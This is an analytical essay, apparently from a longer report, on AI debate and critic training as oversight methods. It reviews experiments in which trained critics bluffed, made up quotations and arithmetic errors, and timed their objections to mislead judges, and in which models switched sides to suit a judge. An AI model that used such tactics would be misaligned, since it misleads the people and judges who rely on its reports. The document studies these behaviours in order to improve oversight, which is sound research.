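A debater can win more often by finding better evidence or by learning what impresses the judge. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters quoted 96% more words from the story after training than before. The consultants seemed to quote about 70% less, though that estimate is very uncertain. By the end of training, 98% of the material the consultants quoted in their second speech was repeated from the first. This happened even though the judge was instructed to trust only genuine quotations from a consultant.

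The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge. Arnesen and colleagues used an untrained GPT-4o to judge the same models, and its results correlated closely with the original judge's for debaters (0.98) but much less for consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned habits that worked on the original judge in particular. Debaters probably had less to gain from such habits, because an empty assertion looks weak next to an opponent's quotation.

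The most direct evidence comes from debates with one speech per side, where the judge sees the same format in debate and double consultancy and only the models' training differs. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with speeches from models trained to debate, although the difference at the final stage could be due to chance. Training against an opponent seems to have improved the speeches themselves.

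However, more quotation doesn't always mean better evidence. In the debate about the travelling family, the fully trained model defends the money answer by quoting the grandfather's complaint that "these '23 models" of their vehicle were never any good. It argues that this shows a financial motive because the family bought the vehicle in a commercial transaction. The quotation is genuine, but it has nothing to do with why the family is travelling. A judge who can check only that the words appear in the story has to notice that they are irrelevant from the argument alone.

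The result about consultants is also less settled than it looks. *NYU Debate Training Update*, a preliminary account of the same project, reported that in baselines without debate's distinctive features, judges also became more accurate as the models improved. In the final experiments, the trend for consultants disappeared with two speeches. With one speech it was positive but could easily have been chance. Debate has the better record, but these experiments don't establish that practice helps the judge only when the model has an opponent.

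Recent models argue far better than the ones in these experiments. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model won 51.2% of its Oxford-style debates against experienced human debaters and ranked sixth of 21. Raters generally scored it higher than people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about equal on most aspects of substance, including evidence and originality. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems changed people's minds more than world-championship debaters did. The advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. After practising with a coaching tool, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

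The amount of information a model supplies is a doubtful sign of honest argument, because a model can also supply a great deal in favour of a falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. When allowed to lie, the models could raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Nobody argued back in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

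In the same experiments, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories, and other models became much less effective at promoting them when the prompt allowed only accurate information. A debater that refuses its side or defends it weakly would spoil a debate experiment, just as weak arguments did in the abandoned NYU project on code.

### Arguing against a measured view

In the story experiments, the false answer is usually also the one the debater would reject, so the experiments can't separate the effect of arguing for a falsehood from that of arguing against one's own view. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to isolate the second effect by using questions without an agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

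The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) about 300 such questions. Each model answered every question five times, and they took its most common answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated each other from both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

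All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. In debates where the speakers took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3 when each defended its own view. It fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing for the opposing view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge already leaned towards one side. When both debaters spoke at once, the researchers collected 24 verdicts on each question, using different debaters and reversing their sides. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same side, so it mattered little who was arguing. Many of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, also have an answer that most people would find obvious. If Haiku disapproves of bribes, it will tend to side with whoever argues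 against them, and a debater that shares this view will look more persuasive when defending it.

Suppose a judge ignores the speeches and always votes for its own view, and a debater shares that view on 80% of questions. The debater will win 80% of the time when it argues for what it believes and 20% when it argues against it, even if its speeches are equally good in both cases. To rule out this effect, researchers would also need to measure the judge's view and focus on questions where it differs from the debater's.

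Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for each side. It tended to rate the arguments *against* the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They were also slightly more aggressive towards the opponent. Perhaps a model has to work harder to argue against its own view, or perhaps the obvious side of a dilemma needs less explanation. If GPT-5 shares the other models' views, its bias should have pushed the ratings the other way, so this result is harder to dismiss than the one about persuasiveness.

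The two results suggest that models argue an assigned side as well as they can. A well-written case may still lose because the judge leans against its conclusion. If the judge has no leaning, or leans towards the error, the same skill could win the debate for the wrong side.

Like earlier experiments that asked a model for its own answer, these tests show that a model's answers are consistent, but not that it believes them. A model may have learned in training to give a respectable answer to questions about bribes, and that answer is little evidence of how it would act or what it would defend under pressure. Carro and colleagues call their method "relatively weak", but it is good enough to show which side a model takes by default.

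Models easily abandoned even that default. Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side after describing a judge likely to hold the opposite view, such as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched without a description. The researchers had prompted them to win by convincing the judge, so switching was a sensible way to follow instructions. In open debate, a model may therefore choose its side based on what it knows about the judge instead of which answer it thinks is right.

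When the debaters took turns, the one that spoke second won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. A critic that has the last word may therefore win some votes because of its position alone.

### When the judge can see everything

Experiments that hide nothing from the judge are a harder test of whether the argument itself helps. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests, debate helped much less when no article was hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues also gave the debaters no private text in their 2026 comparison of human and AI judges. The debaters argued for assigned statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

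People who read a debate gained the 16 points of accuracy already described, while the accuracy of those who questioned a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate readers started 10 points lower, which makes the contrast less impressive. The two groups' final scores were 9 points apart, and with about a hundred people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. People were more reliable when they were confident. Among debate readers who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, including those who later discussed the question in groups, 74% were right.

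Most of the AI judges gained little from the debate. The commercial models were already right on 85% to 93% of the questions beforehand, so they had less to learn. This fits the idea that debate works largely by giving judges information they lack. There was no hidden story for the human judges to learn about, but the debaters still knew far more about the subjects than those judges did.

Ignorance alone isn't enough, however. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates, slightly worse than tossing a coin. It had plenty to learn but apparently couldn't tell the better case from the worse one. Two other small models also lost accuracy, though possibly by chance.

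Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start with a true or false general belief about the subject. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instructed belief isn't much like a person's conviction, though, since a judge that keeps it may only be following its prompt.

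Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, reached a more favourable conclusion about AI judges. They used disputed claims about Covid-19 and climate change, and debate outperformed consultancy with every kind of judge they tried. After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8% and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the small models that lost accuracy in Carro's study.

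The two findings can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues mainly compared each judge's answers before and after debate. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can make a weak judge much less accurate. Debate may reduce accuracy by less than that and still leave the judge less accurate than with no help. For training, the comparison with no help is at least as important, since a designer could have the judge grade the answer alone.

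### Separating the clash from the evidence

Models assigned opposite answers reliably argue against each other, but in the story experiments the judge may benefit mostly from the quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story will do better with some of it than with none, whoever chooses the passages and whether or not the debaters disagree. Experiments with hidden texts have given the most consistent gains, and the quotations seem likely to explain a large part of those gains.

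An experiment could test this by separately varying how the debaters get their answers and how much of the text the judge sees. Using the same questions, debaters and judge, researchers would assign opposite answers in half the debates and let both debaters choose their answers in the other half. In each half, the judge would sometimes have the full text and sometimes only the debaters' quotations. The questions would have to be hard enough that a judge with the full text still made mistakes, because otherwise the debaters could not improve the judge's accuracy.

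Two more conditions would show where the benefit comes from. In one, the judge would get only the quotations from an assigned debate, without the arguments. In the other, a single model with no side to defend would select the same number of words from the text. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a useful refinement, an experiment in which an honest debater argues against a dishonest one about invented material. Researchers can adjust the gap between the debaters' knowledge and the judge's, so they could look for the point at which debate stops helping.

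If judges did as well with only the quotations as with the full debate, the arguments would add nothing. If those quotations were also no better than the neutral model's selection, assigning sides would be unnecessary even for finding evidence. But if opposing debaters found passages that the neutral model missed, assigning sides would be useful for the reason Tirole gave for hiring advocates: each side has an incentive to search. Only an improvement among judges who already had the full text would show that opposing arguments help them reason about evidence they can see, which is the help a judge needs with the letters problem.

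## What does a critic learn when it is paid to win?

A judge who can see the whole problem needs a critic whose arguments help with the reasoning. In 2026, two teams tried to train such critics on competition mathematics by rewarding the critic when the judge turned against the proposer. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how often either side misled the judge. In both experiments, the proposer became more accurate with a critic than without one, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge. In one experiment, the gain in accuracy was clear only with a weak judge.

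### Two experiments

One is the DeepMind run that produced the letters problem. The other comes from the team whose debaters kept writing the same solution when nobody assigned them sides. That team trained a smaller model on MATH, a public collection of competition problems.

| | MATH experiment | DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | Qwen3-30B | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |
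| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | The harder part of MATH | A private set at the level of a national competition |
| Turns | Solution and critique, or those plus a rebuttal and a last reply from the critic | Solution and critique, or those plus a rebuttal |
| Longest critique | 768 tokens, or over 500 words | 50 to 150 words |

In the MATH experiment, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy, where the judge marked the solution without hearing a critic, but lower accuracy than training on the true answers. With the stronger judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already sort right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. The team ran each version only once and admits it worked harder on the debate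 prompts than on the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen had largely mastered these problems before training, which they think is why the team capped Qwen's reasoning.

The DeepMind problems left more room to improve. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them, and the proposer started slightly below that but soon passed it. At its best, the proposer solved 72.6% of new problems when it trained against the judge alone, 74.7% when it trained with a critic, and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. The usual way to express this is as a share of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

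(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% figure is less certain than the two-point gain it is based on, because the ceiling of 77.3% comes from one run, compared with three for the judge alone and four for debate. If the ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

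Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, while with a critic it stayed near its best. This matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. The gain also wasn't easy to get by other means. Kenton and colleagues tried having the judge choose between two solutions, and having the proposer write in short numbered steps, and both did worse than the plain baseline.

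### Was the judge misled, or the training just slower?

To track how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the right solutions accepted and the wrong ones rejected, while FP and FN are the wrong solutions accepted and the right ones rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. Plain accuracy can hide a failing judge, as these invented figures for 100 solutions show:

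| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Misled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Misled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 49% | 0.28 |

In the DeepMind baseline, the judge's correlation fell steadily while the proposer's reward rose, the pattern in the second row. The judge's written responses also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Its weights never changed, so the difference must have come from the solutions it read. With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer.

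Differences in training complicate this comparison, though. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (how far each step moves the model's weights) to a quarter of its usual value for debate. Also, only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. If learning scales in proportion, a whole debate run trained the proposer about as much as the first eighth of a baseline run. They report no baseline at the lower rate, so some of the stability could be the same decline happening more slowly.

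I doubt that this explains everything → 

a slower run of the same training wouldn't obviously reach a higher peak, and the debate run did, after about 40% of its steps. Better evidence comes from runs with a deliberately weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its response. Its correlation held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. If both versions of debate used the reduced rate, the rate can't explain the difference between them, although the longer version spends even less of each batch on solutions. A fairer test would train the baseline at the lower rate until it earned the same reward, and then compare accuracy.

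### How a misled judge can still teach

In the MATH experiment's four-turn debates, the Llama judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising.

The invented judge in the last row of the table shows how this can happen. It is wrong about half the time, but it accepts 29% of right solutions and only 3% of wrong ones, so a right solution is still almost nine times as likely to earn a reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the general rule for a common training method that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. Let J be the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The average advantage that training gives right answers over wrong ones is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Training therefore favours right answers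 when J is positive and wrong ones when it is negative. For a fixed share of right answers, J/σ is proportional to the MCC, so by this measure the judge misled by the critic gives a stronger training signal than the one misled by the proposer, despite being much less accurate.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers deliberately added errors to the unit-test marking of programs. The model's best score was 0.892 when 5% of correct programs failed and 5% of wrong ones passed. It was 0.896 when half of the correct programs failed and 5% of the wrong ones passed. It fell to 0.781 only when half of the correct programs failed and half of the wrong ones passed. The results come from a single random seed, so the small differences aren't meaningful, but wrongly failing half of the correct programs evidently did little damage.

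Unlike those errors, a debater's aren't random. A proposer learns to give answers that the judge wrongly accepts, which is how the DeepMind baseline went wrong. It also learns to avoid answers that the judge wrongly rejects. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the grader had treated that kind of answer as doubtful. If a critic could always get short proofs rejected as incomplete, the proposer might stop writing them, including the good ones.

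### The reward overrode the instruction

Kenton and colleagues gave most of their critics the "Honest Broker" prompt, which allowed them to agree with the solution and described misleading the judge as a direct failure of the role. In one run, the prompt instead asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and forbade any suggestion that it was correct. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both prompts produced the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour. Training rewarded disagreement even when the prompt allowed agreement. This finding comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, not a count of honest and dishonest critiques, but it is the most important result here for anyone deciding whether to assign a critic its side.

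In other runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer, and training overrode that instruction too. The proposer complied at first, sometimes clumsily, and one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, its accuracy rose to about the same peak as a normally prompted proposer's, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error.

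By contrast, when the critic was told to deceive the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors, and training didn't correct this because the inventions won votes. The proposer still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic. Training therefore favoured honest proposers, because right answers are easier to defend, but it discouraged critics from being honest whenever honesty meant conceding.

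The judge's prompt was more accurate than the critic's. It included a warning that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. An Honest Broker had no such instructions, but it was rewarded for doing so.

### Real gaps, nitpicks and inventions

With the standard judge, the DeepMind critics relied on two kinds of objection. They pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and these objections convinced the judge. They also objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number could be complex, which sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

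Even a real gap in a solution can mislead the judge here, because the judge rules on the final answer, and a solution that skips a step may still reach the right one. Kenton and colleagues note that this makes the judge's job harder, since a judge that has seen a flaw in the reasoning can no longer rely on the proposer's result and may have to solve the problem itself.

The critics facing the weakened judge were worse. They made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and nearly all their valid objections were about copying mistakes. In one debate, the proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations, xʸ = yˣ and y = ¾x. The critic asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative but never said what was wrong with it. That request wasn't a lie, but it gave the judge nothing to check. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard, and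 the judge accepted the solution.

In the MATH experiment, the critic learned to call every solution incomplete or unproven, using harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then declare the solution wrong in its last turn, so the proposer had nothing to answer in its rebuttal and no chance to reply afterwards. Similar tactics appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

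A critic under pressure to win can also find real errors. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling 50 critiques of each solution and favouring those that most lowered the judge's opinion of it. On five of ten programming questions, this selection favoured critiques that included an input on which the program failed. One question asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. The program being critiqued used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which fits the one example in the question. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, concluded that the formula matched them all, and called it wrong anyway. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right.

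In a stronger critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length 1. The formula gives 6, the critic claimed the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The formula does fail on this case, but the right answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge rewarded the critic in full for a real counterexample with wrong arithmetic. On another question, the critic couldn't find a counterexample even in its strongest critiques, and favouring those critiques made the proposer less accurate.

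### Why the motive to search fades

Whether a critic keeps looking for real flaws depends on how much more often it wins by pointing them out than by bluffing. Suppose it wins 90% of the time when it points out a real flaw and 70% of the time when it bluffs with a blanket attack that would fit any solution. Suppose also that a share p of the proposer's solutions is correct.

A critic that always uses the blanket attack wins 70% of its debates. A critic that searches first wins 90% of the time when the solution is wrong, assuming it always finds the flaw. When the solution is correct, there is nothing to find, so it falls back on the blanket attack and wins 70% of the time. Searching therefore gains

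0.9(1 − p) + 0.7p − 0.7 = 0.2(1 − p)

| Share of solutions that are correct | Gain from searching first |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

As the proposer improves, there is less to gain from checking its work. The real decline is probably steeper, because the remaining errors will tend to be harder to find. If the critic finds only half of them when p is 0.9, the gain drops to 0.01.

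The DeepMind method softens this a little. It compares several critiques of the same solution, so when a solution is wrong, the critique that finds the flaw keeps its full 20-point advantage. But wrong solutions fall from five in ten to one in ten as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. When the solution is correct, training compares bluffs with each other and reinforces whichever works best, so the critic gets more practice at bluffing as the proposer improves.

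Bluffs also carry over from one problem to the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained proposers on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge transferred to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Critics' bluffs presumably transfer too, since a stock complaint about missing justification fits any proof, unlike a point about letter 9.

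In this example, a designer can most easily change the 70% rate at which the judge accepts the blanket attack. If that rate were only 30%, searching would gain 0.6(1 − p), which is still 0.06 when 90% of solutions are correct. That may be why the critics facing the standard DeepMind judge kept finding real gaps, while those facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

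In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that a lying critic can still do its job. Once training ends, they keep only the proposer's first answer, so nobody will rely on what the critic said. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. In their view, the proposer's solutions should improve if they have to survive such attacks.

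Buhl and colleagues expect more of the critic, relying on it to point out flaws in work that people have trouble judging. A critic that reports flaws in everything doesn't help people find the real ones. Kenton and colleagues are uneasy about this too, writing that the critic's use of bold type, capitals and demands that the judge find "catastrophic" errors "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

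The mathematics results favour the first view, since the proposer improved while the critic bluffed. But researchers know this only because they had the correct answers. Debate is meant for tasks such as judging a policy report, where nobody could calculate the judge's correlation with the truth and so nobody would notice if it turned negative. A proposer might then learn to write reports that are hard to attack because they make few definite claims. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder on subjective questions to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

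Developers also can't fully discard the critic, because the DeepMind proposer and critic share their weights. They can remove the critic's prompt but not what the model learned from bluffing. This is in tension with the main reason Kenton and colleagues give for using debate, which is that rewarding a model for cheating may make it behave worse in general. If that is true of a proposer that fools the judge, it could also be true of a critic that does so with the same weights. Training two separate models would avoid the problem but double the memory needed. Testing the trained model's honesty outside debates would show whether the extra memory is worthwhile.

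A dishonest critic is an even bigger problem if developers want to use debates after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running the full debate to catch bad behaviour in a deployed model. Someone would then have to act on what the critic said, and if it objected to everything, its objections would not help them tell bad behaviour from good.

The first view therefore seems good enough for tasks where developers can check a reasonable sample of the answers, because they could see the proposer getting worse and stop. Where they can't check, they couldn't tell whether the proposer was improving or only becoming more convincing, and a critic's honesty would be one of the few things that could reveal the difference.

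### Word limits and other remedies

The DeepMind results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, the proposer gets a reward of 0 for right and wrong solutions alike, so it has nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues therefore deducted reward in proportion to how far a critique exceeded its limit, but did not restrict the critic's private reasoning. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

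The drawback of a word limit is that a short critique can't explain a complicated error. The objection to 128 in the letters problem fits easily into 50 words, because one typing order that the solution missed is enough to refute it. A mistake that takes half a page to explain doesn't fit, so the critic may be more likely to win with a simpler but less accurate complaint. Word limits could therefore hide the subtle flaws that debate is supposed to expose.

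Researchers have suggested several other remedies, and have tried some of them:

| Remedy | Status | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Let the proposer reply | Helped the weakened DeepMind judge but not the standard one | The proposer also took up capitals and accusations |
| Have both sides write their last statements at the same time | A proposal from the MATH team | Prevents a late reversal but not a false objection |
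| Penalise critiques that the proposer exposes as spurious | A proposal from the MATH team | The proposer gains by calling every critique spurious |
| Give the judge better rules | A proposal from the DeepMind team | The judge already had orders to ignore persuasive language |
| Use a stronger judge | Slowed the spurious critiques in the MATH experiment | People may have no stronger judge to use |
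| Let the critic agree | Promising with untrained critics | Depends on a judge who usually rejects bluffs |
| Reward the critic for being right | Works when researchers have the answers | Debate is for cases where they don't |

The most direct remedy seems to be letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did with untrained critics. But the option to agree has to be in the reward as well as the prompt, and even that may not be enough. Suppose the critic gains a point for winning a disagreement, loses one for losing it, and gets nothing for agreeing. With the hypothetical judge who accepts 70% of blanket attacks, attacking a correct solution still earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the critic would keep attacking. Early DeepMind runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and neither did runs with an untrained critic.

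Experiments that use ground-truth answers are more revealing. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether each solution was right. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, so it was capable of more honest criticism than it produced under the ordinary reward. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it learned only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a critic rewarded both for accurate verdicts and for feedback that helps the solver improve its solution. Its analysis became deeper, and it could identify the faulty step even though its training never scored individual steps.

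Developers could train a critic this way on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them. But if they later rewarded it for winning, that reward might override this training, just as it overrode the Honest Broker prompt. If they stopped training the critic instead, the proposer might learn to get around it.

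## Does self-play keep the opposition varied?

A critic that stops learning gives the proposer a fixed target, so debate training usually updates both. But in self-play, each debater's opponent is a copy of itself, which can become a weak test. The two may cycle through the same strategies, forget how to answer tactics that neither still uses, share a blind spot that neither can exploit, or settle into a single routine. Researchers first encountered most of these problems in games.

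### Going round in circles

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against its own latest version. If that version plays rock, the next one learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. The fourth version only draws with the first and loses to the second, even though training seems to be working because each version beats the one before it.

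*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why this happens in some games and not in others. In a transitive game, every player has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two players' ratings, so the higher-rated player always wins. If each new version beats the last, it also beats all the earlier ones, and self-play makes steady progress. In a cyclic game, a player's results average out to zero over all possible opponents, so getting better against one means getting worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

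Debate probably has both. A critic that gets better at checking algebra should do better against any proposer, but tactics could go in a loop. Imagine a proposer that writes short solutions and loses to a critic that complains of missing steps. The proposer learns to write out every step, which defeats that complaint but gives the critic more lines to misquote. Short solutions then work better again, because they contain little to misquote, and the complaint about missing steps comes back. (The theorem covers games in which both players have the same moves. To fit debate into it, each model would have to play both roles and add up the results.)

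A stable win rate doesn't rule out a loop like this. Rock and paper each draw against themselves, so a player that switches from one to the other keeps the same score in self-play. Conversely, a critic that keeps checking solutions in the same sensible way will win less often as the proposer makes fewer mistakes.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, which trains a player against a mixture of all its earlier versions. A player that meets rock, paper and scissors equally often gains nothing by switching between them. Balduzzi and colleagues compared several methods of this kind with ordinary self-play on two games about dividing limited resources, and self-play did worst in both. When they kept every version that self-play had produced, instead of only the final one, self-play still did worst in one game but slightly beat two of the three alternatives in the other. Part of self-play's weakness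 therefore came from discarding earlier versions.

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether this could work in debate, where the number of possible speeches, N, is enormous. In their theory, a debater finds the best reply to everything its opponent has said so far, with some random noise added. Over T rounds, its total shortfall against the best single speech grows like √(T ln N). If a speech is a string of 1,000 binary symbols, ln N is only about 693, so the average shortfall per round drops to roughly 0.1 after 70,000 rounds, ignoring constants. But the theory assumes a method that can find the best reply on request, and finding that reply is the hard part of training a debater.

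The experiment is much narrower in scope than the theory. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 easy questions about stories, without any additional training. The judge was right more often when the debaters chose their words more randomly and saw slightly inaccurate scores, but the improvement barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045, one-sided), and only in one of the three versions tested.

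### A league of opponents

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players build armies while seeing only part of what their opponent is doing. Some types of army beat others, much as rock beats scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a paper on a program that plays the game, describes how a player trained by self-play can keep improving yet forget how to beat an earlier version of itself.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured this forgetting in a simplified version of their training. Plain self-play produced a player rated 1,519, and mixing self-play with practice against past versions produced one rated 1,540. The ratings were nearly equal, but the players differed in their win rates against whichever of their own past versions was hardest for them to beat. Averaged over training, this win rate was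 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for the methods that kept past versions as opponents.

Even practice against past versions didn't make the program strong enough, so the team built a league with three kinds of player:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play against current and past members of the league, and more often against the ones that beat them.
- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for flaws in them.
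- League exploiters play against all past players and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The exploiters periodically go back to a starting model trained on human games, which stops them from drifting into the league's habits. In the simplified training, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league ran for 44 days, produced almost 900 distinct players, and ended with a program rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

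DeepMind compares an exploiter to a friend who helps someone practise by exposing their mistakes. An exploiter only has to beat one opponent, so it doesn't need to be good at StarCraft in general. Exploiters are a kind of assigned opposition, and using them worked better than having every player try to beat everyone. A debate league could similarly keep old critics and add new ones whose only job is to defeat the current proposer.

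An exploiter's win in StarCraft always reveals a real weakness in its opponent, because the rules of the game decide the winner. In a debate, a critic with the same job could win by exploiting a weakness in the judge instead. A league of such critics might produce many different arguments that mislead the judge.

Variety in StarCraft also depended on human examples. The developers rewarded some AI players for following strategies from human games and penalised them for straying too far from human play, because they would almost never find a whole new strategy by chance. A language model trained on human writing starts out with many ways of arguing, but a reward for winning doesn't by itself encourage it to keep them.

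### Blind spots that copies share

A program can also become very strong without meeting the opponent that would beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play and was much stronger than any human. The researchers froze a copy of it and trained a new program, the adversary, only to beat that copy. With less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level.

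The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect. The same trick beat other leading Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

This is another loop, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Some researchers had argued that such loops fade as players become more skilled. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes a proof that self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games where nothing is hidden. Go is such a game, so KataGo's losses show how far practical training can fall short of the proof's ideal. Debate may fall even further short, because debaters reason in private and sometimes have to speak at the same time.

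The weakness was hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) alternately trained KataGo to resist an adversary and the adversary to beat it again. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. But a newly trained adversary still won 81% of its games against it, with less than 5% as much computing used to train it as was used for the defender. The new adversary won with another variation on the ring, which people find no harder to handle than the original.

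Tseng and colleagues also trained a program with a different type of neural network and found the same weakness. They therefore suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of thinking gives a player little reason to explore. They ruled out the type of network but did not test self-play directly. Still, their explanation fits how the ring goes unnoticed. If neither copy sees the danger, neither tries to create it, so neither loses a game by missing it. Similarly, if two copies of a debater both overlook letter 9, neither will use it against the other.

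Buhl and colleagues propose freezing one debater and continuing to train the other. Essentially the same procedure exposed KataGo's weaknesses, which is a good reason to use it, but its results can mislead. In the Go experiments, three of Tseng's intermediate defenders seemed to hold up well, but the team thinks the adversaries trained against them had got stuck in training. A developer would need to train several new critics from different starting points before trusting a proposer that survives. People would also have to check whether a successful critic had found a real flaw, since the judge's verdict can't settle that the way the rules of Go settle who won.

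### When a model sets its own exercises

Recent experiments with language models also found a loss of variety in another form of self-play, where one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them. The writer is rewarded for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the problems stop becoming more varied early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. It suggests that this happens because nothing checks a question in ordinary language the way the rules of a game check every move.

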